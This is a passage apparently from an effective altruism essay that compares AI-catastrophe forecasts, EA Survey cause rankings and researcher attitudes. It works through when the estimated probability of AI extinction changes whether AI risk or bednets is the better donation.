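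The panel's 10% for rapid progress isn't necessarily too low, because it also depends on how governments and companies would respond. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and their poor record on benchmarks is weak evidence about whether they are right.

The next few years will not settle who was right about catastrophe, either. In the tournament, the experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030 and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. Because both groups thought it so unlikely, a period without one would be almost no evidence for either forecast over the other. Smaller disasters should come sooner. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

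### What people rank first

The best evidence about what effective altruists rank first comes from the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey. About 1,850 people rated how much priority each of several causes should get for resources, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
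| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

The 35% is a share of people, not a credence. If 35 out of 100 people were 95% sure that AI is the top cause and the other 65 gave it a 1% chance, their average credence would be about 34%. But all 100 might have a credence of 20%, with 35 of them rating AI a top priority because they think its expected value is higher. The survey had no question about how sure people were, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

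Survey respondents could rate more than one cause as the top priority, and some must have done so, because the top-priority ratings in the table add up to 106%. A high rating for AI also doesn't mean that someone wants it to get all the resources. When asked how effective altruists should divide their resources, respondents on average gave about 35% to all longtermist causes together, including global catastrophic risks, and about 37% to helping people in the near term.

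AI's rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and AI now shares first place with global health. People tend to rate AI higher if they consider themselves highly engaged in effective altruism, think the long-term future matters most, or are comfortable supporting work that is unlikely to succeed but would achieve a great deal if it did. People who rate AI highly also tend to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts, so many of them probably didn't base their ranking on a survey of AI researchers.

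AI researchers seldom name extinction as their main worry. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% did so when asked an open question. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are compatible with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, because someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry mostly about things that are already happening. In the same survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

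Conversely, people who think the danger is great don't always want more money spent on it. The survey of summit attendees, whose median estimate of existential risk was 25%, asked whether people working on such risks should put more or less into each area. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more, and the rest towards less. By contrast, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power.

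One reader pointed out that some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more money for one area means less for another, while others assumed a growing one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high probability of catastrophe is enough to determine where the next dollar should go.

### When a lower estimate changes the ranking

Some effective altruists think the exact probability hardly matters. They consider it a waste of time to argue over whether the risk is 10% or 20%, since anything above 1% would make AI the most important threat to humanity's survival. Others reply that people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of two, and that the most important risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

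The earlier comparison with bednets can show when the exact probability matters. It finds the cost per life saved by dividing the money spent by the expected number of lives saved, which is the risk times the number of lives at stake times the share of the risk that the money would remove. The table assumes, as before, that the next $1 billion removes about 0.23% of the risk and that bednets save a life for $4,000.

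| Risk of extinction from AI | Cost per life, counting the 8 billion people alive today | Cost per life, counting 100 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About $110 | Under 1 cent |
| 10% | About $540 | About 4 cents |
| 1% | About $5,400 | About 43 cents |
| 0.1% | About $54,000 | About $4.30 |

For a donor who counts only people alive today, AI ranks first if the risk is above the 1.4% found earlier, and bednets rank first if it is below. Going from 50% to 10%, or from 1% to 0.1%, therefore doesn't change the ranking. For a donor who counts 100 trillion future lives, AI ranks first until the risk falls to about one in a million. This may be why many people who rank AI first accept the claim that precision hardly matters, since they are more likely than others to care most about the far future.

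The present-focused donor needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 1.4%, but that is hard to tell from the surveys. The 10% from the 2026 panel is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. If it killed exactly a tenth, the expected deaths would be the same as from a 1% risk of extinction, and bednets would still rank first, but if such catastrophes usually killed everyone, AI would rank first by a wide margin. AI Impacts' 10% is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that it includes futures in which people lose power but stay alive.

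The switching point also depends on tractability, and falls back to about 0.3% if spending $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. One effective altruist who argued that a 1% risk is enough admitted they knew of no work that directly estimated how much different projects would reduce the risk.
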